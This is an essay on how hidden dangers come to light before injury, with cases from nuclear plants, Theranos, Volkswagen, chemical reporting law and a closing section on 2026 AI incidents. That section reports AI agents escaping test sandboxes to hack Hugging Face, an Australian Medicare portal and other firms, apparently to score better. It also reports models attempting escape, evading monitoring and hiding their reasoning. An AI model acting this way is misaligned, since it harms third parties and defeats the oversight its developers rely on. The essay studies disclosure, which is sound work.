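An employee who sees evidence of a danger can report it before an accident, a cluster of illnesses or a lawsuit reveals it. In the best-documented case, a detective and a group of site workers exposed faulty construction and false records at a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the plant never produced nuclear power.

### From seeing a danger to stopping it

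An employee first has to see and understand the evidence, which is easier for an inspector than for someone who handles one small part of a project. Most people then tell a manager. If the manager fixes the problem, the public usually never learns of it. If the manager refuses, the employee must decide whether to tell someone outside the company, and may lose their job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they do. An outsider will want something to check, usually documents, because the company can claim that a former employee is acting on a grudge. Finally, the evidence has to reach someone able and willing to stop the work.

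The warning about the DC-10's cargo door never left Convair. The *Challenger* engineers warned managers but did not go public until after the crew had died.

Secrets that many people know are harder to keep. Suppose each employee who knows of a danger has a 5 percent chance of going through all these steps. If 20 employees know and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

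1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

Employees influence one another's decisions about whether to report a hazard. Others become afraid to speak if the company punishes the first person to complain, and more willing if investigators take that complaint seriously.

### The Zimmer nuclear plant

In 1972 Cincinnati Gas & Electric and two other utilities began building the William H. Zimmer nuclear power station in the village of Moscow, Ohio, with the Henry J. Kaiser Company as main contractor. Federal rules required a quality-assurance programme, in which inspectors check the work and keep records of materials, welds and repairs. Nobody can judge a finished weld just by looking at it, so these records are a large part of the evidence that a plant is safe.

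In 1979 Cincinnati Gas hired a private detective, Thomas Applegate, to investigate doctored timecards. (He is not the Dan Applegate who wrote the DC-10 memo.) According to Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*, he concluded that bad construction at the plant was a greater danger than the timecards, but the utility ignored him and fired him in 1980. That February he took his allegations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He reported faulty welds, but also drunkenness, theft and belt buckles made from nuclear-grade steel, and including these lesser charges may have made his allegations easier to dismiss.

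The NRC's regional office investigated in the spring and, according to Time, found no problems. But a list of documents in the NRC's files includes a notice of violation from that investigation, so the office seems to have found something, though it rejected what Applegate had told it about the welds.

Applegate then turned to the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that helps whistleblowers. Its lawyer, Thomas Devine, challenged the investigation itself. In December 1980 the group complained to a federal agency that could press other agencies to follow up whistleblowers' disclosures. The NRC's internal auditors investigated and reported in August 1981. According to Miami Valley Power Project (1982), a citizens' group contesting the plant's licence, they found that the regional office had been wrong about the welds, and that construction crews had quietly repaired some of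 them while the NRC's inspector was reviewing inaccurate paperwork on them. In comments on the auditors' report, kept by the NRC, the investigator said that he had destroyed his field notes some months after finishing, as he normally did.

Meanwhile, a second insider, a former quality-control inspector at Zimmer who had moved to another site, had contacted the regional office on 18 November 1980. In January 1981 the office began a much larger investigation, during which more workers came forward. Keppler (1981), the head of the regional office, sent a summary to other nuclear plants. His investigators had interviewed more than 90 people and found false records and harassment of inspectors. Five inspectors swore that construction workers had doused them with water during inspections. In Kaiser's log of defects, someone had painted over the entries for two inspectors' reports with correction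 fluid. One of the reports dated from 3 February 1981, three weeks after the investigation began. Later that month Kaiser's quality-assurance manager had three more reports cancelled and the copies removed.

The regional office still let construction continue. In April 1981 it made the utility hire more quality-assurance staff and recheck its contractors' inspections. When the Government Accountability Project asked it in May to suspend construction, the office replied that the request contained no new information, according to a letter in NRC's files. In November it proposed a fine of $200,000. NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1982) divides this into $50,000 for false documents, $50,000 for harassing inspectors and $100,000 for failing to run an adequate programme. The office had some reason not to stop construction. The false records meant that nobody could vouch for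 the plant, but they didn't prove it was badly built, and most of the office's own tests had found nothing wrong with the hardware.

By September 1982 the utility's own review had found about 4,200 departures from requirements, and workers were redoing about 70 percent of the structural welds. In August the Miami Valley Power Project had bypassed the NRC's regional office and asked the agency's five commissioners to stop the work. The commissioners stopped it on 12 November 1982, 33 months after Applegate's first complaint. NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) describes a plant "of indeterminate quality", where crews might be adding new metal on top of unacceptable welds. Zimmer was about 97 percent complete. According to Time, the NRC had never before halted construction so late.

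The following year Bechtel, an engineering firm the utility had brought in, estimated that finishing the plant properly would raise its total cost to $3.1 billion, about 13 times the 1969 estimate. The owners had already spent $1.6 billion. On 21 January 1984 they announced that Zimmer would burn coal instead. In their motion to withdraw the licence application, attached to a letter from Keppler (1984), they promised to remove the nuclear fuel and to cut and cap the reactor's main steam and water pipes. The coal-fired station opened in 1991.

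### What the Zimmer disclosures achieved

The Zimmer reactor never ran and so never hurt anyone, which makes it a clear case of disclosure before injury. Nobody knows how much harm the disclosures prevented. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach), the NRC's 1984 report to Congress, expressly did not assess how far the defects at Zimmer and four other troubled projects had affected safety. The owners gave up the reactor because of its cost, but much of that cost came from having to prove that the plant was sound, and the NRC might not have insisted on proof if nobody had complained.

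Altman and colleagues also say that some of the delay arose because NRC staff tended to want stronger grounds for acting on construction problems than on problems at a running plant, since an unfinished reactor is no immediate threat. The lack of immediate danger gave the whistleblowers time to raise problems before anyone was hurt, but it also made officials feel less urgency.

The regulator concealed evidence too. Time reports that Devine used a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that an NRC official had ordered investigators to withhold and even destroy documents about Zimmer.

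In another case recorded by the NRC, a former construction worker's allegations led the agency to confirm defects in a nuclear station's concrete and then to find deeper management failures.

### Millstone

In 1992, George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found a problem at the company's Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut. When staff refuelled the oldest of its three reactors, they routinely moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only about a third. They had also sometimes moved it sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed. If the cooling system failed at the wrong moment, the pool could boil.

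Galatis argued with his managers for well over a year before he went to the NRC. Some NRC staff had known about the practice for years and had let it continue. In August 1995 he and a campaign group filed a formal petition, and in March 1996 Time put his story on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service, for various reasons, and none could restart without a vote by the NRC's commissioners. The first restarted in 1998, but the reactor Galatis had complained about never ran again.

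Nobody had been hurt, so this case also counts as "before injury". As at Zimmer, officials did very little until they came under outside pressure.

### A skyscraper that engineers repaired in secret

The 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York opened in 1977. It stands on four columns, one at the middle of each side, instead of at the corners. In 1978, after questions from a student, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, recalculated the effect of winds blowing against the corners and found that they would load some braces 40 percent more heavily than he had allowed for. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld.

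LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would strike about once in 55 years, which meant a 17 percent chance of collapse within ten years. If a power cut disabled the machine that steadied the building, a once-in-16-years storm would be enough.

He told Citicorp, which agreed to repairs. Welders reinforced the joints at night between August and October 1978, while city officials and the Red Cross prepared an evacuation plan. The bank told the public there was no danger, and a newspaper strike helped keep the story from getting out. In early September a hurricane moved up the coast, then turned out to sea. The public learned what had happened from a *New Yorker* article in 1995.

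By the dates used so far, this case counts as "before injury", because the evidence reached city officials within weeks and nobody was ever hurt. But the people who worked in the tower or lived near it were at risk for part of a hurricane season and didn't find out for 17 years. Without the article, the case would have been forgotten, like other early disclosures that historians cannot count.

The danger may also have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. In 2019 engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, used modern methods to analyse wind on a building of this shape. They found that winds against the corners were not the threat he had feared, and suggested re-examining whether the repairs had been necessary. He could not have known this in 1978, and the new welds cost far less than a collapse would have, but Citicorp may be another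 early warning that looks like a false alarm in hindsight.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, and began selling tests through Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Tyler Shultz, an employee, saw that the company's machines gave inconsistent results. In 2014 he complained to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and, under a false name, to New York State's health department. He and other former staff later became sources for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and Carreyrou's first article appeared the next month. The agency's inspectors found practices that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in 2016 Theranos cancelled two years of results from its own machines.

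By the time the article appeared, patients had been receiving unreliable results for about two years. If a wrong result counts as an injury, Theranos belongs under "before visible harm", although a few doctors were already suspicious. If only physical injury counts, the case is much harder to classify, because few people could show that a wrong result had damaged their health. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not patients.

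### Who reveals corporate fraud

These cases can't show how often employees are the ones who reveal secrets, but economists have counted this for fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) examined frauds reported between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. The working paper covered 230 cases, according to a 2007 summary of the same title by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper. Dyck and colleagues had reduced the sample to 216 by the time the paper was ready for the *Journal of Finance*.

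| Who revealed the fraud | Working paper (2007) | Published article (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial-markets regulator | 6% | 7% |

Employees revealed more frauds than any other group in both versions, but fewer than one in five. They often had little reason to speak. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities for revealing the fraud.

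Money seems to encourage insiders to speak. An American who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15 to 30 percent. Such suits are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the published article, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where this reward was rarely available. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the reward had led to an excessive number of frivolous suits. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because health care may differ in other ways, such as how many employees see the bills.

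Both versions include only frauds that somebody detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, a later study by the same economists, estimated how many go undetected. It compared other companies with the former clients of Arthur Andersen, a large auditing firm, which came under unusually close scrutiny after the firm collapsed in 2002. If fraud was equally common in both groups, any difference in the detection rate shows how much normal scrutiny misses. To illustrate with made-up figures, if close scrutiny exposed fraud at 9 percent of Andersen's former clients and normal scrutiny exposed it at 3 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch a third of frauds at most, since even close scrutiny misses some.

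In the real data, the economists also found that roughly a third of frauds come out. They concluded that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. If only a third of frauds come out, and employees reveal 17 percent of those, employees reveal no more than about 6 percent of all frauds.

### When the secret is a physical danger

The fraud figures do not apply directly to dangerous products. A fraud is usually already costing someone money by the time an employee reveals it, so the 17 percent is not the share of secrets revealed before anyone was harmed. Physical dangers leave fewer traces in public records than fraud does, so employees may matter more in exposing them.

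A physical danger is often harder to report than fraud. Someone who sees a forged invoice knows that it is false, whereas an engineer who thinks a part may fail is making a prediction that colleagues can honestly dispute. It is also hard to offer a reward when nobody has lost any money, though one way is to pay it out of the company's fines. In 2021 the road-safety regulator NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was handling engine defects improperly, although many of the affected cars were already on the road. Applegate's evidence led to a fine of only $200,000, so a 30 percent reward would have been $60,000.

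The economists could estimate how much fraud stays hidden because Andersen's collapse drew attention to its clients' accounts. To do the same for physical hazards, researchers would need an event that opened the safety files of many ordinary companies.

### What the early cases had in common

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could keep the Zimmer and Millstone reactors from running. Keswani, the journalist who warned about Bhopal, had no comparable body to turn to. But the NRC used its power only after outsiders pushed it, so whistleblowers may also need somewhere to appeal if the regulator first turns them down.

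Outsiders could also inspect the hazard. Investigators can X-ray a weld, and Carreyrou could have his own blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory. An AI company employee who worries about how a future system will behave may have nothing an inspector can check so directly.

The inspectors also had documents. Nuclear rules required Kaiser to log defects, so even an entry hidden under correction fluid was evidence. Without that requirement, they would have had only their memories to rely on.

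Finally, the Zimmer plant could still be stopped. Delay cost its owners about $500,000 a day, but nobody yet depended on its electricity and no defective product had reached customers. By contrast, asbestos was already in buildings and workers' lungs when its makers' letters became public.

These conditions do not guarantee early disclosure. The case of the DC-10's cargo door met all of them after the Windsor flight, but the engineer's memo stayed inside Convair until after the Paris crash.

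## Outside tests and duties to report

Evidence of a hidden danger can also come out without a victim or a whistleblower, when outsiders test the product or the law requires the company to report what it knows. Engineers who measured emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road in 2014 exposed pollution that no doctor could have linked to a particular patient's illness. Reporting laws have given American regulators thousands of unpublished studies of chemicals, although many arrived years late.

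### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a new car may emit. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Regulators traditionally measured them in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers realised that their new diesel engine could not meet the American limit without compromises they did not want to make, so they designed software that recognised the test. One clue was that the steering wheel hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

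In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that advises governments, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in normal driving. The ICCT expected diesels sold in the United States to do well because American limits were strict, and it hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It did not suspect Volkswagen. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle and back.

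Results published in May 2014 showed that in road tests a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory.

These figures did not prove cheating, since a faulty part might have had the same effect. When Californian and federal regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results.

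In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the software, against instructions from superiors, according to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The disclosure helped, but regulators already had measurements that the company could not explain away. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception to regulators on 3 September, and the public learned of it on 18 September.

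Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from the 482,000 American cars had caused about 59 early deaths since 2008, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. Roughly 18 million Americans died in those years, so nobody could have noticed 59 more or identified who they were. The case counts as "before visible harm" because a disease cluster would never have exposed it.

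Sixteen months passed between the publication of the road tests and the admission. If the number of these cars on the road grew evenly from 2008, about 20 of the 59 deaths fall in that period. Volkswagen could not have repaired every car at once, so an immediate admission would have prevented only some of those deaths.

The test cost less than $100,000 and did not require Volkswagen's cooperation, because anyone could get the cars. The law also set an emissions limit to compare the results with, and the regulators could keep new models off the market. European officials had similar evidence. The European Commission's own scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than the limits allowed, but no European authority exposed the software.

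Most of the hazards described so far would have been harder for outsiders to test. Outsiders could not have walked into Goodrich's plant to measure the vinyl chloride in the air, and they would have needed access to a DC-10 to test its cargo door.

### What chemical companies must report

A duty to report is meant to reveal hazards that outsiders cannot test for. The broadest American example is Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, first published in 1994, explains that Congress did not believe the chemical industry would share bad news voluntarily. The 2011 edition gives as reasons the asbestos companies' secrecy and a release of the pesticide kepone into Chesapeake Bay, which nobody reported until it had severely damaged aquatic life. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), an essay by former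 officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), adds the liver cancers among vinyl chloride workers.

Anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States must "immediately inform" the EPA when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA at first interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, and in 2003 extended this to 30 calendar days.

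EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) tells companies deciding whether to report a chemical to consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure they need. If a chemical causes tumours or birth defects in animals, the fact that it is in commerce is enough evidence, even if the company is still only researching it. The company does not have to be sure of the risk, and it may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits.

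As under the consumer-product rule, the time limit for reporting starts when a competent employee obtains the information. If a toxicologist finds an old memo about severe health effects, the company may have to report it even if the memo predates the law.

Individual employees also have a duty to report. They can meet it by telling a designated manager, if the company has a proper procedure for such reports. The company must then tell them whether it informed the EPA and, if it did not, remind them that the law protects their right to do so themselves. An engineer in Dan Applegate's position at Convair had no comparable procedure.

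If this law had existed in November 1972, American vinyl chloride producers would have had three weeks to report Maltoni's results, which they kept from American officials for at least eight months.

The duty to report excludes pesticides, tobacco, food and drugs, some of which other laws cover. A company that has stopped making a chemical need not report what it later learns about that chemical. More importantly, the duty covers only what a company knows. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the act did not generally require companies to test new chemicals before submitting them for review, and that companies usually didn't test them.

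### The amnesty of 1991

By 1991 the EPA had concluded that companies were withholding studies they should have reported. Some had found serious effects in animals, weighed them against other evidence, and decided that the risk to people was too small to report. The EPA considered this a mistake because, in its view, the law required companies to report such effects and let the agency judge the risk. The companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the EPA denied.

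The companies also complained that the penalties discouraged them from looking through their files. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so a study withheld for a year could in theory cost a company more than $9 million. The threat of such fines encouraged companies to report new studies on time, but it also gave them a reason not to disclose old ones.

The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) limited penalties for companies that agreed to search their files and hand over everything they should have reported. A company would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. In return, the EPA would not pursue it further for reporting those studies late. The agency warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not sign up.

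Under the original terms of the EPA's compliance audit program, each study a company handed over counted as a violation of the law. After letters from the industry, the EPA softened these terms in April 1991. *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) let companies pay without admitting a violation, treated everything they handed over as a single previous offence, and gave them more time. The EPA also promised clearer guidance on what to report.

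About 125 companies registered, and they had submitted thousands of studies by the time the main phase ended in October 1992, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Later accounts usually put the total at more than 10,000 studies and about $22 million in penalties. If both figures are right, the average penalty was about $2,200 per study, well below the lowest listed penalty, so the cap on penalties must have saved some companies a great deal.

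The ceiling also affected what companies sent. A company reached it with its 167th animal study or its 67th human one, and paid nothing for any study after that. The EPA had said that it did not want a "data dump", but a company with a large archive had good reason to include any study it was unsure about. Some of the 10,000 studies therefore probably concerned dangers that were mild or already familiar, and several could concern the same chemical, so the total is not a count of concealed hazards.

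No published total seems to separate animal tests from reports of injured people. Most of the studies were probably animal tests. The main phase covered toxicology, most of the EPA's guidance concerned effects in laboratory mammals, and the examples of withheld information in its February notice were mainly tumours, birth defects and other effects seen in tests. A study in rats can reveal a hazard before anyone falls ill, but many of the chemicals were already on the market, so a study submitted ten years late may have arrived after the first injuries. Researchers would have to go through the submissions one chemical at a time to count how many studies came out before anyone was hurt.

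Still, the amnesty is the closest researchers have come to seeing inside the safety files of many ordinary companies at once. It shows that unreported evidence was common among large chemical firms, most of which had never had a famous scandal. Auer and colleagues put the total of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. If the amnesty produced more than 10,000 of them, around half of all the reports in almost 40 years came from one offer of low penalties. The comparison is rough, because a submission can contain more than one study. Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg (2000), in *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation*, put the total by 2000 at "over 10,000". If both counts used the same unit, few reports by then would have come from outside the amnesty.

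A later case suggests that the amnesty did not bring out all the unreported information. In 1998 the EPA charged the electronics company Hewlett-Packard with breaking several parts of the act. The company agreed to audit its other sites, and penalties for whatever it found were capped at $600,000. The audit turned up nine reports of substantial risk. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

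DuPont withheld a more serious finding. In 1981 it found PFOA, one of the long-lasting PFAS chemicals, in the blood of a pregnant worker and later in her baby's. The EPA received the evidence only in 2001, from a lawyer suing the company. DuPont had a duty to report throughout those 20 years, but neither the ordinary penalties nor the amnesty had led it to disclose the finding. In 2005 it agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

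### What happened to the reports

When a company does report, the warning can lead to action. In the late 1990s the EPA received reports about PFOS, another PFAS chemical, used to protect carpets and clothes from stains. The reports described unusual and serious effects in animals and showed that the chemical was in the blood of people and wildlife worldwide. After discussions with the EPA, the only American manufacturer, 3M, agreed to stop making it. The EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals. Auer and colleagues present this as the law working as intended, although 3M had held some of its evidence for decades.

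Many reports had less effect, partly because the EPA found it hard to restrict a chemical even when it knew of a danger. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* concluded in 1994 that the act's legal standards were so high that they usually discouraged the agency from using its powers. In the best-known example, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, after a long process, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. A new study of tumours in rats was therefore unlikely to be enough to ban a less notorious chemical.

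From 2019 through 2021, companies could report hazards to the EPA as the law required, usually without the public learning of them. In November 2021 the news site The Intercept reported that the agency had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 but had published only one. EPA employees said that even the agency's own scientists had trouble getting access to them. The agency blamed a lack of resources and began publishing the reports again in early 2022.

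Confidentiality claims hide some of the information for longer. The act lets companies mark trade secrets as confidential, and GAO reported in 2005 that the EPA lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of these claims. EPA officials told GAO that about 95 percent of notices about *new* chemicals contained something confidential. That figure does not cover substantial-risk reports, which are filed separately and often consist of health studies. Bergeson and colleagues explain that companies cannot keep health and safety studies secret under the act, except for details that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions in a mixture.

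Companies could still withhold a chemical's name from the public. Under the 1991 amnesty, a company that claimed a chemical's identity as confidential had to supply a second copy for the public that gave only a generic name. A worker could then read that a certain type of chemical had caused tumours in rats, but would not know whether it was the one in the drum at work. State officials generally could not see the name either. Some told GAO that they wanted the information for emergency plans, so that firefighters would know which factories held highly toxic substances. In 2016 Congress gave states access to confidential data under certain conditions and required the EPA to review more of the companies' claims.

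### Treadmills, generators and watches

The deadline for consumer products is much shorter. A company that obtains information reasonably suggesting that a product has a dangerous defect must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. If it isn't sure, it normally has ten working days to investigate. The Commission has recently penalized some companies that missed these deadlines by a wide margin.

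| Company and product | Penalty | Incidents reported to the company | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton: a treadmill that pulled people underneath | $19.1 million (2023) | More than 150 | 13 injured, 1 child killed |
| Generac: portable generators with a handle that trapped fingers | $15.8 million (2023) | 8 | 8 injured, 7 of whom lost fingers |
| Fitbit: a smartwatch with a battery that overheated | $12.25 million (2025) | 115 in the United States | 78 burned |

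Peloton's figures are for March 2021, when it reported the problem. The figures in the other two rows come from recall notices, which companies publish after they report, so they may include a few later incidents. In all three cases the Commission alleged that the company had waited too long to report, and the company settled without a trial.

Peloton had begun receiving complaints in December 2018, more than two years before it reported. The Commission then wanted a recall, and when Peloton resisted, the Commission warned the public in April 2021 to stop using the treadmill around children and pets. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but agreed to a recall in May and later apologised for not acting sooner. About $16 million of its penalty was for reporting late, and the rest was for distributing recalled machines. The fine for late reporting was about a tenth of the $165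 million in sales that Peloton expected to lose from the recall. A fine that small gives a company little reason to report quickly, especially if the fine is uncertain.

Prosecutors have recently tried a stronger deterrent, charging individual executives. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury found two executives guilty of failing to report that the Gree dehumidifiers their company sold could catch fire. They were the first individuals in the United States convicted under the law that requires such reports.

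These cases cannot show how often companies report late. The Commission announces hundreds of recalls in a typical year but only a handful of penalties, and many of the recalls begin with a report from the company itself. Some of those recall notices list no injuries, and these are probably the largest public collection of hazards made public "before injury", though the companies that reported promptly had concealed nothing.

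The law generally forbids the Commission to release a company's report to the public before a recall or a formal complaint, and the Commission usually has to consult the company before naming its product. In Peloton's case, the Commission had to go through that process before it could warn people, six weeks after the company's report.

### The early-warning data on cars

After the Firestone recall, Congress tried to end the reliance of NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, on plaintiffs' lawyers for its numbers. The TREAD Act of 2000 requires makers of vehicles, tyres and child seats to send NHTSA regular data, even if they don't suspect a problem. Large manufacturers have reported every quarter since late 2003. They list each claim that a defect caused a death or injury, and count property-damage claims, customer complaints, warranty repairs and reports from their own staff and dealers. They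 must also tell NHTSA within five working days when they recall a product abroad, which Ford had not been required to do when it replaced tyres in other countries.

Under section 8(e), a chemical company has to report a study only if it decides that the study shows a substantial risk, and reporting often failed at that step. A car maker only has to count its claims and repairs. In principle, NHTSA could see warranty repairs on a part rising before anyone was hurt.

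General Motors' ignition switch was an early test of the duty to report. The company had been sending data to NHTSA for about ten years when the defect became public, but an engineer working for a bereaved family's lawyer discovered in 2013 that the company had quietly changed the part. In June 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, who audits NHTSA, explained why the data had not helped. A car may have more than 15,000 parts, but manufacturers sorted problems into only 24 broad categories and had considerable freedom in choosing among them. A switch that cut the engine and disabled the airbags might appear under several categories, with too few cases in each to stand out. The auditors also found that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' data were complete and that its staff were poorly trained in analysing them. NHTSA had the Wisconsin trooper's report, but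 its staff overlooked it.

In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties, half of it for failing to report 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries over 11 years. Honda blamed errors in data entry and computer coding, and a misreading of the law. The unreported claims included some about exploding Takata airbags, which eventually led to the largest recall in American history.

Outsiders could in theory find patterns that NHTSA misses, as KHOU's reporter did with Firestone. But while NHTSA publishes claims of deaths and injuries, it keeps counts of customer complaints, warranty repairs and staff reports confidential, because car makers argued that competitors could use them. So only the company and the regulator can see the figures most likely to show a fault before anyone is hurt.

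## Which warnings inside AI companies came out in time

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, but their emails became public only in September. Other warnings from inside AI companies came out before any known harm, though most came after the July attack.

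OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents that had coordinated through a message board escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. The company disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

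### Thirteen events and warnings

Nobody seems to have been physically hurt in any of the 2026 events below. The table therefore also counts an agent entering someone else's system without permission, exposing private data or spending someone else's money as an injury. If only physical injury counted, every row would be "before injury". An asterisk marks a row that is hard to code.

| Event or warning | Developer knew | Public knew | Who made it public | Harm by then | Outcome |
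|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Intrusion into its servers | After visible harm |
| OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring | Months before July | 29 September | Employees, through the press | Attacks on Hugging Face and others | After visible harm |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | July | 30 July | Anthropic | Intrusions at three organisations | Before visible harm |
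| Google's Gemini intrusions, May* | Unknown | September | A press report, which Google confirmed | Intrusions at three companies | Before visible harm |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI told the agency | Access to non-public files | Before visible harm |
| ChatGPT users' images posted online* | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI | Exposure of 53 images | Before visible harm |
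| Four more OpenAI incidents, June | June to September | Mid-October | OpenAI | Unauthorised copying of hospital data, use of someone else's cryptocurrency | Before visible harm |
| Training run that contacted an outside chatbot, 20 September | Same day | By 25 September | OpenAI | None known | Before injury |
| Escape attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 in tests | Before release | 22 September | Anthropic | None known | Before injury |
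| "Tens of thousands" of incidents under investigation* | Over several months | 26 September | Unnamed sources, through the press | None known in most cases | Before injury |
| Safety findings about GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | 28 September | OpenAI and the press | None known | Before injury |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade monitoring | Before release | November | OpenAI | None known | Before injury |
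| Unreleased models that hide their reasoning* | Unknown | 24 November | Unnamed sources, through the press | None known | Before injury |

Six of the 13 rows are "before injury", five are "before visible harm" and two are "after visible harm". The eight famous concealments look far worse, with no clear "before injury" among them, but the two lists have opposite biases. Historians learned of the old cases because of the victims, whereas most of the AI cases became public because a company or its employees chose to talk. This list omits whatever AI companies have kept to themselves.

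The count also treats every row as a separate hazard, but 11 of the 13 concern the same danger, that agents act outside the limits their developers set. Outsiders recognised that danger in July. If those 11 rows are treated as one hazard, everything revealed about it later came out after visible harm. Only the last two rows, about models that can hide what they are doing, would still be "before injury".

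The table leaves out attacks in which outsiders used AI agents, because the developer may have had no evidence to conceal. In November, for example, an attacker's agent probed the AI company Perplexity without success. Perplexity published the details itself, as Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reported on 3 December.

### What the developers found in their logs

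Few of the older hazards came out "before visible harm", but this outcome is common among the AI events. An organisation may not notice that an agent has been in its system. The developer has a log of what the agent did, much as an asbestos company had the list of workers, but the log is useful only if someone reads it.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models had had internet access. It found three cases in which Claude had hacked a real company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. Anthropic mainly blamed its own test set-up, because it had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. That seems a fair account of the cause, but Anthropic had still overlooked the earliest attack for about three months. Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three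 companies, but it is unclear when Google first knew.

The Medicare case has the best-documented dates, because an Australian senator asked for the government's emails and a minister released them on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

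OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first looked at it about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

Tom's Hardware puts the delay between the breach and the email at 84 days, but OpenAI may not have known about the breach for most of that time. OpenAI had its evidence by 12 August at the latest, and the portal went offline on 15 September. The exposure during those 34 days was avoidable. OpenAI said nothing for 29 of them, and the agency spent the other 5 on checks. Anyone else who found the same weakness during that time could have used it.

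The officials then kept the matter quiet themselves. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister announced the breach six days later.

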